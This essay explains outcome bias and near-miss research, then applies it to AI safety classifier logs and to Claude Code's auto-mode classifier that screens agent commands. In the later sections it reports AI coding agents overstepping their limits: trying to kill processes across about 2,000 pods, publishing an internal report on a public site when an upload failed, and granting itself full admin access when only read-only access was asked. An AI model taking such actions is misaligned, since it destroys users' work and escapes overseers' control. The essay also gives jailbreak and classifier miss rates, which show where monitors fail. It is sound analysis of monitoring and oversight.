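Outcome bias means judging a decision by its outcome and not by the risk taken. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, gave 20 students at the University of Pennsylvania a list of 15 medical cases. In one, a 55-year-old man has chest pain that has forced him to stop working. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician decides to go ahead. Each student rated the decision twice, at widely separated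 points in the list, once after reading that the operation succeeded and once after reading that the man died. The scale ran from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct).

The average rating was 0.85 when the man lived and −0.05 when he died. Across all matched pairs of cases, students rated the successful version higher 44% of the time and the failed version higher 9% of the time. In the remaining pairs they gave both the same rating, and many said they had remembered their earlier answer.

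Baron and Hershey told the students about the 8% because a bad result can be fair evidence of a bad decision. If nobody knows what the surgeon knew, a death is some reason to suspect carelessness. Once the judge knows everything the decision maker knew, including the odds, the result adds no evidence about the quality of the decision.

Medical cases are never quite that simple, so Baron and Hershey also used gambles that depended on a fair roulette wheel. In one, a man could take $200 or an 80% chance of $300. Forty students rated his decision on a scale from −30 to 30. If he gambled, the average rating was 7.5 when he won and −6.5 when he lost. If he took the $200, it was 15.1 when the students learned that he would have lost the gamble and 9.3 when they learned that he would have won it.

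The bias may come partly from attention. When a patient dies in surgery, the risk of death comes to mind as an argument against operating, although that risk was 8% all along. Baron and Hershey found signs of this effect when students judged physicians' decisions but not when they judged patients' decisions, so attention can't be the whole explanation.

Twenty students is a small sample. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart case online with 692 people, each of whom read only one version. The last column of the table gives the gap in standard deviations, which measure how much individual ratings vary.

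| Who made the decision | Average rating after success | Average rating after failure | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician | 1.81 | 0.45 | 1.10 |
| Patient | 1.76 | 0.90 | 0.77 |
| Either, as judged by people who said the outcome should not count | 1.71 | 0.96 | 0.64 |

The gaps are larger than in 1988, perhaps because nobody could repeat an earlier answer or because this one case happens to produce a strong effect.

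The last row covers only 44 people. In 1988, seven of the eight students Baron and Hershey asked said the outcome should not count, but all seven still showed the bias. In the newer sample, most people thought the outcome should count. A safety manager who tells staff to ignore how an event ended may therefore face open disagreement as well as unconscious bias.

Neither study had a group that read the case without an ending, as Aiyer and colleagues acknowledge. It is therefore unclear whether a death lowers people's opinion of the decision or a recovery raises it. If a recovery raises it, a lucky escape may raise it too.

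### A mission saved by chance

A near miss ends like a success but has some of the warning signs of a failure. To test whether people respond to the outcome or the warning signs, Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager. In different versions, the manager's decisions led to a successful mission, a failed mission or a near miss in which chance prevented the failure. Participants rated the manager about the same after a near miss as after a success, and very differently after a failure.

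By Baron and Hershey's standard, a manager who took the same risks in all three versions deserves the same rating in each. It is therefore reasonable to rate the manager the same after a near miss as after a success, and unfair to give a lower rating after a failed mission. But a near miss exposes a weakness that an uneventful success does not. Dillon and Tinsley argue that when people treat a near miss as a success, the manager and the organization miss the chance to learn from it.

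Dillon and Tinsley's second set of studies gives stronger evidence of danger because it measured what people chose to do next. In one study, students planned the daily operations of a vehicle that could suffer wheel damage, and their payoffs depended on the results. All the students saw the same failure data, but some also read about earlier near misses. Those students chose the riskier option more often. They did not necessarily estimate a lower probability of failure, but the situation felt less dangerous to them. Dillon and Tinsley call this the difference between felt risk and calculated risk.

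It can be rational to feel a little safer after a harmless event if the event is evidence about the odds. Whether it is depends on what people look at. Suppose a spacecraft's seals fail on either one flight in ten or one in a hundred, and engineers think the two rates are equally likely. They then estimate the failure rate at 5.5%. Suppose also that a failed seal destroys the craft half the time.

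- If the engineers learn only that the next flight landed safely, they should lower their estimate slightly, to 5.4%.
- If they learn that it landed safely with a failed seal, they should raise their estimate to 9.2%, because such a flight is ten times as likely if the seals are the bad kind.

The landing is the same in both cases. The result alone gives an engineer a small reason to relax, but inspecting the seal gives a much larger reason to worry.

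### Disasters that did not occur and disasters that almost happened

Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley later studied natural hazards with Matthew Cronin of George Mason University. In *Why Near-Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes* (2011), they argue that information about past near misses can make people underestimate a hazard and so take fewer precautions. According to a Newswise press release on the research, *Disaster near misses can produce sense of security*, professional risk experts showed the same pattern as the general public.

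Not every near miss reassures people, however. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, tested three decisions: whether to evacuate a home before a hurricane, whether to take a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season, and how to act when drilling for oil in deep water. Participants ranged from people who knew little about the hazard to experts. Those who saw earlier near misses as disasters that did not occur underestimated the danger and made riskier decisions, such as not protecting themselves, while those who saw them as disasters that almost happened were more willing to take precautions.

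Dillon's *Close encounters*, an article for disaster planners, includes among its near misses a hurricane that weakens just before it reaches a city. One resident may remember that the family stayed at home and the house was fine, which the researchers call a resilient near miss. A neighbor may remember that the street would have flooded if the storm had kept its strength for two more hours, which they call a vulnerable near miss. Both accounts are accurate, but the first resident is less likely to leave when the next storm comes.

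Reading a near miss as a sign of vulnerability may only cancel the false reassurance that comes from reading it as a sign of resilience. Dillon says that the vulnerable reading "counteracts the basic resilient near-miss effect", but the comparison is with people who had a resilient account of the event. It doesn't show that a frightening near miss makes people more careful than hearing of no near miss at all.

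Researchers disagree about why near misses encourage risk. Dillon thinks they change people's sense of how dangerous an event would be, not their estimate of how likely it is. If so, repeating the statistics won't help much, and a warning also needs to describe the harm that nearly occurred. Kirshner (2021), in *Construal level theory and risky decision making following near-miss events*, instead attributes the effect to base-rate neglect, which means giving too much weight to the details of the latest case and too little to how often such cases end badly. On this account, putting the general failure rate at the top of a report might help. A safety officer can include both the failure rate and a description of the harm without settling the question.

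### Resilient does not mean that a safeguard worked

Popular accounts often call a near miss "resilient" if a safeguard stopped it and "vulnerable" if it ended well by luck. This fits the ordinary meanings of the words, and researchers sometimes use them in a similar way. *Learning From Mistakes Before You Make Them*, a blog post about a hospital study, quotes the researchers as saying that staff can see a near miss as a success ("we caught the error and delivered great care"), a view they say highlights the resilience of the hospital's systems. The word is natural here, but the example is a near miss in which somebody caught the error.

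Tinsley and colleagues (2012) define a near miss as an event with some real expectation of ending in disaster that, by chance, doesn't. Both kinds of near miss they describe fit this definition, so a resilient near miss is a lucky escape that people have taken as reassurance.

What stopped an event and how people understand it are therefore separate questions, as these invented reactions to a hospital overdose show.

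| What prevented the harm | Read as a disaster that did not occur | Read as a disaster that almost happened |
|---|---|---|
| A pharmacist queried the order | "Our checks work." | "She was the only person between that order and the patient." |
| The patient happened to tolerate the dose | "It can't be that dangerous a dose." | "A frailer patient would have died." |

The 2012 experiments, which cover harm averted by luck (the bottom row), found that luck reassures people, as safeguards do, unless something draws their attention to how close the harm was. Someone who borrows the terms for the difference between the two rows will instead expect luck to worry people.

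This limits how much it helps to record the cause correctly. Suppose a company logs the chatbot's lethal painkiller answer as "luck-averted, no harm". The entry is correct, and an analyst can use it to count the failure against the chatbot's checks. But a manager who reads forty such entries in a month may conclude that users are sensible and seldom act on bad advice. An entry is more likely to work as a warning if it adds that the dose would have killed the man and that he didn't take it only because he changed his mind.

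Under aviation's Event Risk Classification, analysts already name the most credible accident that could have followed, which gives readers something close to the vulnerable account. It is uncertain whether this changes how readers feel, because the hurricane, cruise and drilling studies did not test scoring schemes. Writing every entry in alarming terms would be a mistake, because some errors were never close to harming anyone, such as a prescription error that a pharmacist corrects two days before the first dose, and staff who read constant alarms may stop paying attention to them.

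### Evidence from pilots, airlines and hurricanes

Most of these findings come from experiments in which participants read short written stories. Typically, the researcher chooses which facts to mention, participants decide within minutes, and nobody is in real danger. Much of the work also comes from the same small group of researchers. This makes evidence from people with experience of the hazard, and from records of what organizations did, especially useful.

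*Cognitive psychology research suggests pilots could be learning the wrong lessons* (Dolan, 2019) describes an experiment in which Stephen Walmsley and Andrew Gilbey had 142 pilots read stories about a pilot who takes off in doubtful weather. The pilot in the story has no instrument rating, the qualification for flying without being able to see outside. In one ending the flight is uneventful, in another the pilot flies into cloud by accident but turns back, and in a third the pilot enters cloud and crashes. The participants thought that the pilots who crashed had made worse decisions and taken more risk, even though they had taken off in the same conditions. They judged the close calls much like the uneventful flights.

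This supports Dillon and Tinsley's result, with a different team studying a different profession. The close call was not pure luck, though, since the pilot turned the aircraft around. Walmsley argues that getting out of cloud may take considerably more luck than never entering it. Most participants flew small aircraft and had limited experience, and Walmsley cautions against applying the results to all pilots.

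In a second study, 62 pilots estimated how likely each of three planned flights was to end safely, in a turn back or in a crash. Ten days later, they learned how each flight had ended and tried to recall their estimates. For flights that ended safely or in a crash, they recalled higher estimates for that ending than they had given. This is hindsight bias, and it makes outcome bias harder to correct because, after a safe landing, a pilot may sincerely remember having expected one.

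Airline records show a similar pattern in what companies do, as one would expect from the experiments. Peter Madsen, Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley studied US airlines from 1990 to 2007 and found that they became safer after accidents, both their own and other airlines'. They also improved after near misses in which the danger was obvious, but not after those without clear signs of serious danger. The records can't show what anyone felt, and the difference may have other causes. For example, an obvious near miss is likely to attract a more thorough investigation.

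Evidence from hurricanes is less clear. In 1996, many people in South Carolina evacuated for Hurricane Bertha, which hit North Carolina instead, and Hurricane Fran approached later that year. Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter looked for a "cry wolf" effect, in which people who had evacuated unnecessarily would refuse to leave again. Dillon reports that they did not find one, and that the unnecessary evacuations played only a minor role in decisions about Fran. These evacuations differ from the near misses in the experiments because the people who left had taken the precaution, but they show that a false alarm need not make people ignore the next warning.

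### Which near misses staff say they would report, and which they do

How people read a lucky escape also affects whether they report it. Olivia Jung, Amy Edmondson and colleagues surveyed 78 staff in a hospital department that treats cancer with radiation. The staff read scenarios, based on real practice, in which a patient came closer and closer to harm, and said how willing they would be to report each one. They were more willing to report a near miss if they saw it as a failure than if they saw it as a success.

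The survey also measured psychological safety, the belief that a person can speak up without being punished or embarrassed. Psychological safety made almost no difference to willingness to report a near miss that stayed far from the patient, but it mattered a good deal when the near miss nearly caused harm. *Learning From Mistakes Before You Make Them* quotes the researchers as calling this effect "huge". On this evidence, a department whose staff are afraid to speak up may lose reports of its closest calls while still receiving the trivial ones, and its log would then make its work look safer than it is.

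A follow-up study, *Psychological Safety and Use of Incident Reporting Systems* (Jung et al., 2023), compared a survey of psychological safety among 89 people in a radiation-oncology department with the department's incident reports from 2018. Attending physicians felt safest, averaging 5.68 on a seven-point scale, but physicians submitted the fewest reports. Radiation therapists felt least safe, at 3.56, and averaged 1.35 reports each. Physicists and dosimetrists, who plan the radiation doses, also had low scores and submitted the most reports, averaging 1.78 each.

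This can be consistent with the survey, because a person may be more willing to report when they feel safer, even if the professions that feel safest report least. Interviews with 24 staff members suggest why those professions report least. One physician said that if there was a big problem, the quickest thing was to talk to the manager. A nurse said that staff used the reporting system when they felt nobody was listening. A computer form let people raise a problem without confronting someone senior.

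Other studies of nurses suggest that feeling safe is only part of the explanation. *Perceived reporting-system function, reporting barriers, and formal near-miss reporting*, a survey of operating-room nurses in China, found that nurses who rated their workplace's attitude to safety more highly were either more likely or less likely to formally report near misses, depending on which other factors the analysis included. In *Understanding nurses' experiences with near-miss error reporting omissions in large hospitals*, nurses described near misses as a natural part of the daily routine. One with 12 years' experience said that problems she had long overlooked no longer seemed big enough to report.

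A questionnaire scenario can't capture this habituation well, because it describes a single event and asks the reader to think about it. It also gives every respondent the same events, whereas a therapist who treats patients all day may encounter far more errors than a physician who sees them once a week. The number of reports per person therefore depends on both how many errors people encounter and how willing they are to report them. Counts of real reports by profession are also incomplete, because 74 of the department's 203 reports in 2018 were anonymous and Jung and colleagues could not tell which profession had sent them.

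## Requests blocked by an AI model's safety classifier

An AI company's software can record every request that a classifier blocks, whereas hospital staff choose which near misses to report. The log can therefore be complete, but it is hard to interpret because a student's harmless question and a poisoner's request can leave identical entries.

### The layers of defense

Companies that run the strongest chatbots usually defend against dangerous requests in three ways. They train the model to refuse. They run classifiers that read the request, the answer or both, and block what looks dangerous. They also review accounts that keep setting off the classifiers.

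OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes three safeguards for biology, chemistry and hacking. In higher-risk uses, classifiers monitor the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes as it writes. If they detect signs of a harmful answer, the text on the user's screen pauses while a separate check decides whether to block it. In every conversation, a fast classifier looks for these sensitive topics and passes what it finds to a slower model, which compares the answer with a list of threats and blocks high-risk answers. An account that reaches a set level of risk may get closer automated review, sometimes human review, and in serious cases a ban.

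OpenAI trains the model's refusals separately from the classifiers to "decorrelate" them, so that a request that gets past one layer is less likely to get past the next. Leveson criticized the Swiss cheese model for assuming that layers are independent.

A user whose request is blocked may still get an answer. When a classifier flags a request to Claude Fable 5, a model Anthropic released in 2026, the software sends it to the less capable Opus 5, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026).

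### How developers measure the errors

A classifier's false-positive rate is the share of harmless requests it blocks, and its false-negative rate is the share of dangerous requests it lets through. Developers can estimate the false-positive rate from live traffic, since nearly all of it is harmless, but they need a test set of known dangerous requests to estimate the false-negative rate.

Lowering a classifier's threshold catches more dangerous requests but also blocks more harmless ones, so the developer largely chooses the false-positive rate. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared several of Anthropic's classifiers by first setting each to flag 0.1% of a public collection of chatbot conversations, and then measuring how many attacks got through.

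*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes Anthropic's first system, which had one classifier for requests and another for answers. Anthropic reports that in automated tests, 86% of attacks succeeded against the unprotected model and 4.4% against the protected one. On 5,000 random conversations from its Claude.ai service, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, which was not statistically significant. The classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

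The 2026 system adds only about 1% to compute, according to Anthropic, because a probe (a very simple classifier that reads the model's activations) screens all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to a larger classifier. Cunningham and colleagues ran the system for a month in shadow mode, scoring live traffic without acting on it, and it flagged 0.05% of queries. That figure includes any correct flags, so it is an upper limit on false positives.

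Testers also attacked the system for an estimated 1,736 hours. In about 198,000 attempts, they found one high-risk vulnerability, meaning an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. These figures don't give a false-negative rate, because many attempts were presumably drafts of the same attack, and an attack that got a detailed answer to only one question did not count.

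According to OpenAI's system card for its earlier GPT-5.6 models, its monitoring system missed 5.2% of high-risk cases in biology and 19.4% in cybersecurity. OpenAI made the test set deliberately hard, using borderline cases from real traffic, conversations its investigators wanted the system to catch, and synthetic examples. The system might miss a smaller share of ordinary dangerous requests, but skilled attackers were much more successful at getting past the safeguards. In every round of testing, the UK's AI Security Institute found attacks that worked across many forbidden hacking requests, often within hours, though it could see details of the safeguards that real attackers can't.

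The figures on the same card suggest that cases that are hard for one check are also hard for the other. In biology, the check on the request missed 12.3% of cases and the check on the answer missed 10.3%. If these misses were independent, both checks would miss only 1.3% of cases. The system as a whole missed 5.2%, four times as many, assuming that it counts a case as caught when either check flags it. In cybersecurity, independent misses would give 5.1%, but the system missed 19.4%, barely better than the answer check alone.

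SecureBio, an outside organization, tested GPT-6 Astra with its safeguards on. The table puts its results beside the others.

| System | Dangerous requests let through | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 2025 classifiers | 4.4% of automated test attacks | 0.38 points more refusals in 5,000 conversations |
| Anthropic's 2026 classifiers | One high-risk vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts | At most 0.05% of live queries |
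| GPT-5.6 monitors | 5.2% in biology, 19.4% in cybersecurity, on a hard test set | Not given |
| GPT-6 Astra with safeguards, SecureBio's test | 17.1% | 4.7% |

The rows can't be read as a ranking because SecureBio's figures include the model's own refusals, and its harmless requests come from a biology test, whereas most live traffic has nothing to do with biology. SecureBio's figures are more useful for comparing two models on the same test. GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of the earlier family, let through 33.8% of the dangerous requests and blocked 1% of the harmless ones. Astra let through about half as many dangerous requests but blocked nearly five times as many harmless ones.

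### What one block proves

Suppose the log shows that the classifier blocked a request about nerve agents with a score of 0.97. This proves that the classifier gave the request a high score, but not what would have happened without the classifier. There are four possibilities for what would have happened.

| Who asked, and for what | Without the classifier | Did the classifier work? | Did it avert harm? |
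|---|---|---|---|
| A nursing student asks how to treat nerve-agent poisoning | The student gets a useful answer | No, it was a false alarm | No |
| A man asks for a recipe, and the model would have refused | The model refuses | Yes | No, the refusal would have been enough |
| A bored teenager asks for a recipe, and the model would have answered | The teenager reads it and forgets it | Yes | No, luck would have been enough |
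| A man with the materials and a target asks for a recipe, and the model would have answered | People die | Yes | Yes |

Only the last block averted harm, but the last three all count as successes for judging the classifier's reliability, because each stopped a dangerous request. A company can ignore the differences between these three when it calculates a failure rate, but not when it claims that its classifier prevented 300 attacks.

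#### A harmless request

Developers block many harmless requests on purpose. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked because it judged that the model could give real help to someone making a biological weapon, and it did not yet have a precise classifier. Anthropic said at launch that its safeguards as a whole triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. In Anthropic's testing, an August 2026 update cut the number of biology requests sent to a weaker model by about 85%. The number of blocked biology requests would have dropped steeply that month even if just as many people had been trying to make weapons.

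Anthropic still blocks a "safety margin" of requests that are very likely harmless, and its definitions differ on whether these blocks are errors. The August article calls them false positives. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 describes false positives as uses that the classifier "is not intended to block", which seems to exclude the margin. A published false positive rate could therefore fall because Anthropic had counted fewer blocks as errors.

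Even a block that follows the rules exactly may prevent no harm. Anthropic's example of research that is hard to classify is captopril, a blood-pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating toxic parts of snake venom. A chemist doing similar work today might have a request blocked as dual-use, meaning useful for both good and harm. The classifier would have worked as designed, but the block would only have delayed the chemist's research.

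#### A request the model would have refused

Models differ in how often they would have refused a blocked request without the classifier. In Anthropic's 2025 tests, the unprotected model blocked 14% of the attacks. OpenAI tested its models with their classifiers off on a fixed set of attacks, including requests for severe biological harm. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 10.3%, and GPT-6 Astra refused 98.2%.

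If the same request classifier were placed in front of each model and blocked 1,000 such attacks, about 897 of the blocks would have prevented an unsafe answer from GPT-5.6 Sol, but only about 18 would have done so for Astra. The log would show 1,000 blocks in both cases. The numbers would differ for other attacks, because attacker models designed these to defeat earlier GPT models, but the gap is too large to ignore.

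If the classifier blocked the model's answer, the log can include the text, so a reader can see whether the model was complying. If it blocked the request before the model answered, nobody knows what the model would have done.

#### A request that would have led nowhere

Telling a curious teenager from a man planning an attack requires knowledge of the person, which the company rarely has. OpenAI thinks someone making a biological weapon would probably need repeated, tailored help over many steps, so it worries less about one response getting past one layer. If that is right, a single block seldom decides whether an attack happens, though a series of blocks followed by a ban might. Account review helps because a person who asks once and moves on looks different from one who returns every evening for a month to ask about the next step of the same procedure.

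### A million requests, ten of them dangerous

Because dangerous requests are so rare, a classifier with low error rates can still produce a log made up almost entirely of false alarms. In an invented example with error rates that resemble some measured ones, a chatbot receives a million requests, ten of them dangerous. The classifier catches 95% of the dangerous requests and blocks 0.4% of the harmless ones.

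- Dangerous requests blocked: 10 × 0.95 = 9.5 on average
- Harmless requests blocked: 999,990 × 0.004 ≈ 4,000
- Share of blocks that are real: 9.5 / 4,009.5 ≈ 0.24%, or about one in 420

Suppose the classifier blocked about 4,000 requests, nine of which were harmful. If the model would have refused seven of those nine anyway, and one of the other two users would never have acted on the answer, then one of the roughly 4,000 blocks averted harm.

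Even if a better classifier blocked only 0.05% of harmless requests, the log would have about 500 false alarms and the same nine or ten real catches, so only about one block in 54 would be a real catch. For half the blocks to be real catches, the classifier could block only about one harmless request in 105,000.

The total number of blocks is also almost useless as a measure of danger. If the number of dangerous requests doubled to 20, the expected total would rise from 4,009.5 to 4,019. Nobody would notice that increase, because the number of false alarms would typically vary by about 63 by chance between batches of one million requests. Nor would anyone notice if the classifier deteriorated and caught only half of the dangerous requests, which would lower the total by four or five.

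The total number of blocked requests is a good measure of the false-positive rate, since nearly every block is a false alarm. Cunningham and colleagues therefore reasonably used the share of live queries flagged as a measure of inconvenience to users.

### Why a block is weaker evidence than a relief valve opening

A relief valve can stick or open early, but the plant also has gauges that measure the pressure, so an engineer can count the demands on the valve without relying on the valve itself. The engineer can also compare the pressure readings with the record of valve openings to find unnecessary openings and times when the pressure passed the limit and the valve stayed shut.

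A classifier both decides which requests are dangerous and blocks them, so its log counts a demand on the safeguard only when the classifier judges a request dangerous. If it wrongly judges a question about snake venom to be dangerous, the log records a demand that never occurred. If it wrongly judges a weapon request to be harmless, the log omits both a demand and a failure, and the request is listed with the million others that were allowed. Chemical engineers divide failures by demands, but that is impossible here because the log contains neither number.

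US nuclear operators face a milder version of this problem. They check the state of the plant to classify each startup of a safety system as valid or invalid. The same check on a blocked request requires a person or another system to read the request and judge it again.

### What would make the log informative

#### Reading a sample of the blocks

Experts could read a random sample of blocked requests and judge which were dangerous. This measures the share of false alarms with little effort, but in the invented example a sample of 400 blocks would contain about one real catch. To learn about real catches, auditors should also read all the highest-scoring blocks and those from accounts with many blocks. They should record the score and classifier version with each entry, or a change of threshold will look like a change in users' behavior.

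#### Reading requests that went through

An audit of blocked requests can't find the harmful requests that the classifier missed. Randomly sampling allowed requests is hardly better when misses are rare. With one miss for every two million requests, a reviewer who checked 10,000 allowed requests would have about one chance in 200 of finding one.

In the two-stage design, auditors would do better to look at the queries that the probe passes to the larger classifier. Of a million queries, the probe would pass about 55,000, and the classifier would clear nearly all of them. Auditors could rank the cleared ones by score and read those that came closest to being blocked. A slower and stronger model could reread many more. Neither method would find a dangerous request that the probe confidently scored as harmless, so developers would still need to test with requests they know to be dangerous.

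#### Recording whether another layer would have held

Waymo's engineers re-ran each takeover in a simulator without the test driver. An AI company can do the same with a blocked request by sending it to the model in a closed system, with the classifier off, and recording whether the model refuses. This is easier than simulating traffic because the engineers don't have to guess how other drivers would react. They should run each request several times, since a model may refuse once and answer the next time. They could then delete any answers and keep only a record of whether the model refused and a rating of how much harm the answer could have done.

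Re-running blocked requests without the classifier separates those the model would have refused from those that only the classifier stopped. It can't show what the user would have done with the answer, or whether they would have reworded the request after a refusal. A company could apply a similar method to classifiers that check an agent's actions, whose consequences are often easier to predict.

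All three kinds of audit require the company to keep the requests for a while. The trade publication VKTR reports that Anthropic requires 30-day retention of all traffic on its strongest class of models, partly to detect attacks spread over several requests and partly to reduce false positives. OpenAI has promised some customers that it will not retain their data, and it acknowledges that it therefore can't always explain in detail why its monitoring of AI agents paused or ended a conversation.

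## AI agent commands stopped before they run

When a classifier blocks a chatbot's answer, nobody knows whether the person asking would have used it. The effect of an agent's command is much easier to predict. If a coding agent (an AI agent that writes software) issues a command to delete a database and nothing stops it, the data is gone within seconds. Stopping the command has probably prevented harm, unless a backup or another later safeguard would have done so.

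### Who decides whether a command runs

Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent. In Manual mode, it pauses before most actions that edit files, run shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) or use the network. It shows the programmer the action and waits for a yes or no.

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans have started in auto mode since August 14, 2026. In this mode a classifier makes most of the decisions. The product's documentation, Anthropic's *Permission modes*, gives the order in which the software handles each action:

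1. It applies the user's own rules, such as always allowing a certain test or never allowing a certain upload.
2. It allows actions that only read, and edits to most files in the project folder.
3. It sends nearly everything else to the classifier, which allows or blocks the action before it runs.

The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's commands. It does not read the agent's explanations because they could persuade it to make a bad decision, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. It compares the command with a list of dangerous kinds of action and then checks whether the user authorized it. For example, if a user asks the agent to "clean up old branches" (old lines of work on the code) and the agent tries to delete them from the shared server, the classifier should block the command, since the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

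When the classifier blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and usually tries something safer. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software goes back to asking the user. The user can also override the classifier by approving an action from a list of recently blocked ones.

### A mass deletion that did not run

Anthropic's staff use auto mode by default, and Anthropic describes three actions that the classifier stopped during this internal use. In the most serious case, an agent in a long session tried to kill processes across about 2,000 pods, the units in which a computing cluster runs its programs. It had also queued deletions that would have shut down training jobs on hundreds of GPUs. The classifier flagged the commands before they ran.

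This is an intercepted event, and the harm is easy to work out from the command. The amount of harm would have depended on whether the agent's account had permission to delete those jobs and how recently the jobs had saved their progress.

It is less certain that the other two commands would have caused harm. An agent that could not upload a report to an internal drive tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. Another agent, asked to set up read-only access to billing, chose a cloud role with full administrative control. The classifier was right to stop both, but luck might have prevented harm without it. The report might have gone unread on the public site, and an excessive permission does no damage until someone misuses it.

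Three successes chosen by Anthropic can't show how often the classifier fails. To measure that, the company had to know which commands were dangerous before anyone judged them.

### One dangerous command in each of 1,053 sessions

Anthropic ran a seeded test, in which researchers plant a harmless imitation of a dangerous event to see whether a safeguard catches it. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated but not what for. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it ran nothing dangerous, because only the text had changed.

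The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%, and the classifier blocked 937, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved and allowed six that they refused. By subtraction, the testers and the classifier both stopped 137 commands and both allowed 110.

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
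| Person approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The table suggests that people and the classifier tend to miss the same commands, which limits how well each can cover for the other. People caught 14.6% of the commands that the classifier caught (137 of 937) but only 5.2% of those it missed (6 of 116). If the two had been independent, people would have caught about 16 of the 116. A gap this large would arise by chance less than one time in a hundred.

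The classifier and human review together would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for the classifier alone. Human review would have added so little mostly because people rarely caught anything. Even if people's mistakes had been independent of the classifier's, human review would have added only ten catches.

Some commands probably gave neither the user nor the classifier much information to judge them by. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about AI agents and users' files, and found that the way users reviewed actions had contributed to 105 of them. In 31 reports, users had approved a prompt that gave them too little information. For example, a prompt to run a setup script looks routine but authorizes whatever code the script contains. The classifier can have a similar problem. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the developer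 Simon Willison imagines a software package whose instructions include a step to fetch model files before running the tests, using a tool that actually steals data. He doesn't see how any version of auto mode could protect against that. A person who saw the same innocent-looking command would be no better able to detect the theft.

### Tired reviewers

Early in a session, the testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands. After 50 or more prompts they refused only about 5%, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

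Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures compare different people. People who click quickly get through more prompts, so they may have been overrepresented among those who reached 50 prompts. Habituation is still the likelier explanation for most of the fall, and programmers describe it themselves. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. One interviewee said that reading each request and deciding "really is exhausting". In the survey, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time.

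People who say they read prompts carefully may not do so by the fiftieth one. The testers' results suggest that surveys overstate how much people read, though the testers and the survey respondents were different people in different settings.

### How far to trust the 13.6%

Anthropic was testing its own product, and published the result in the article announcing that the product would become the default. If the dangerous commands in the test resembled the classifier's own list of things to block, the result would have overstated its accuracy. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode in spring 2026 on harder, deliberately ambiguous tasks, where the user's aim was clear but the permitted scope was not. The classifier did much worse. Among the actions that reached it, it missed 70.3% of those it should have blocked and blocked 31.9% of those it should have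 allowed. Of all the actions that changed something, 36.8% never reached the classifier because they were edits to project files.

The comparison was also unfair to the human testers. They worked in an environment built for the study rather than on their own projects, so they had nothing to lose if a command wiped it. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 30.8% said they were more careful at work than on personal projects, and 76.6% said they checked requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more closely than other requests.

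A programmer at work also knows better than the testers could what their own instructions to the agent meant. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined in an earlier version, the classifier recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. The user is the best judge of that. This advantage can't be measured by having people review commands for somebody else's task, so real programmers may catch more than 5.2% of the classifier's misses.

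People caught more in an independent experiment. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people who did not work in software to supervise an imaginary assistant through 18 actions in one day. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. Participants who approved every action one by one blocked 59.6% of the overreaching actions. Most of this group's apparently mistaken approvals were mild. Thirty of 34 people allowed the assistant to phone the airport to confirm a flight, and excluding that item, the group blocked about 68%.

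That is several times the rate in Anthropic's study, but the task was easier. More than a third of the actions were out of bounds, there were only 18 prompts, and each described the action's effect in plain language. In ordinary use, a programmer may approve a hundred harmless commands before a dangerous one appears.

Yan's results also cast doubt on the common proposal to have a model pick out suspicious actions and leave only those to a person. In another group, a model approved eight harmless actions and passed the other ten to the participants, including all seven that were out of bounds. Participants still approved 46.1% of those seven. Seeing mostly out-of-bounds actions did not make them much better at refusing, perhaps because some wanted the lounge pass.

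Willison accepts that asking people to confirm every few steps does not keep them safe. But he notes that the classifier still let through 11% of the commands, and he wants more independent confirmation of the company's broader claims. The safety company Apollo Research has done some outside testing, spending two weeks planting synthetic attacks in records of real coding sessions. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier in response, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7% across the attacks Apollo had shared and others it had held back.

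### What a 97% approval rate means

Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code. Earlier in 2026, it put the figure at 93%. The company sees the high rate as a sign that many people click without reading.

A high approval rate alone doesn't show that a reviewer is inattentive, since an attentive one would also approve nearly everything if nearly every command were safe. A similar automated reviewer, which OpenAI uses for its coding agent Codex, approves about 99% of the actions it checks, and boredom can't explain that rate. But OpenAI can also test its reviewer on dangerous commands, and it does so with synthetic data because its real traffic contains too few of them.

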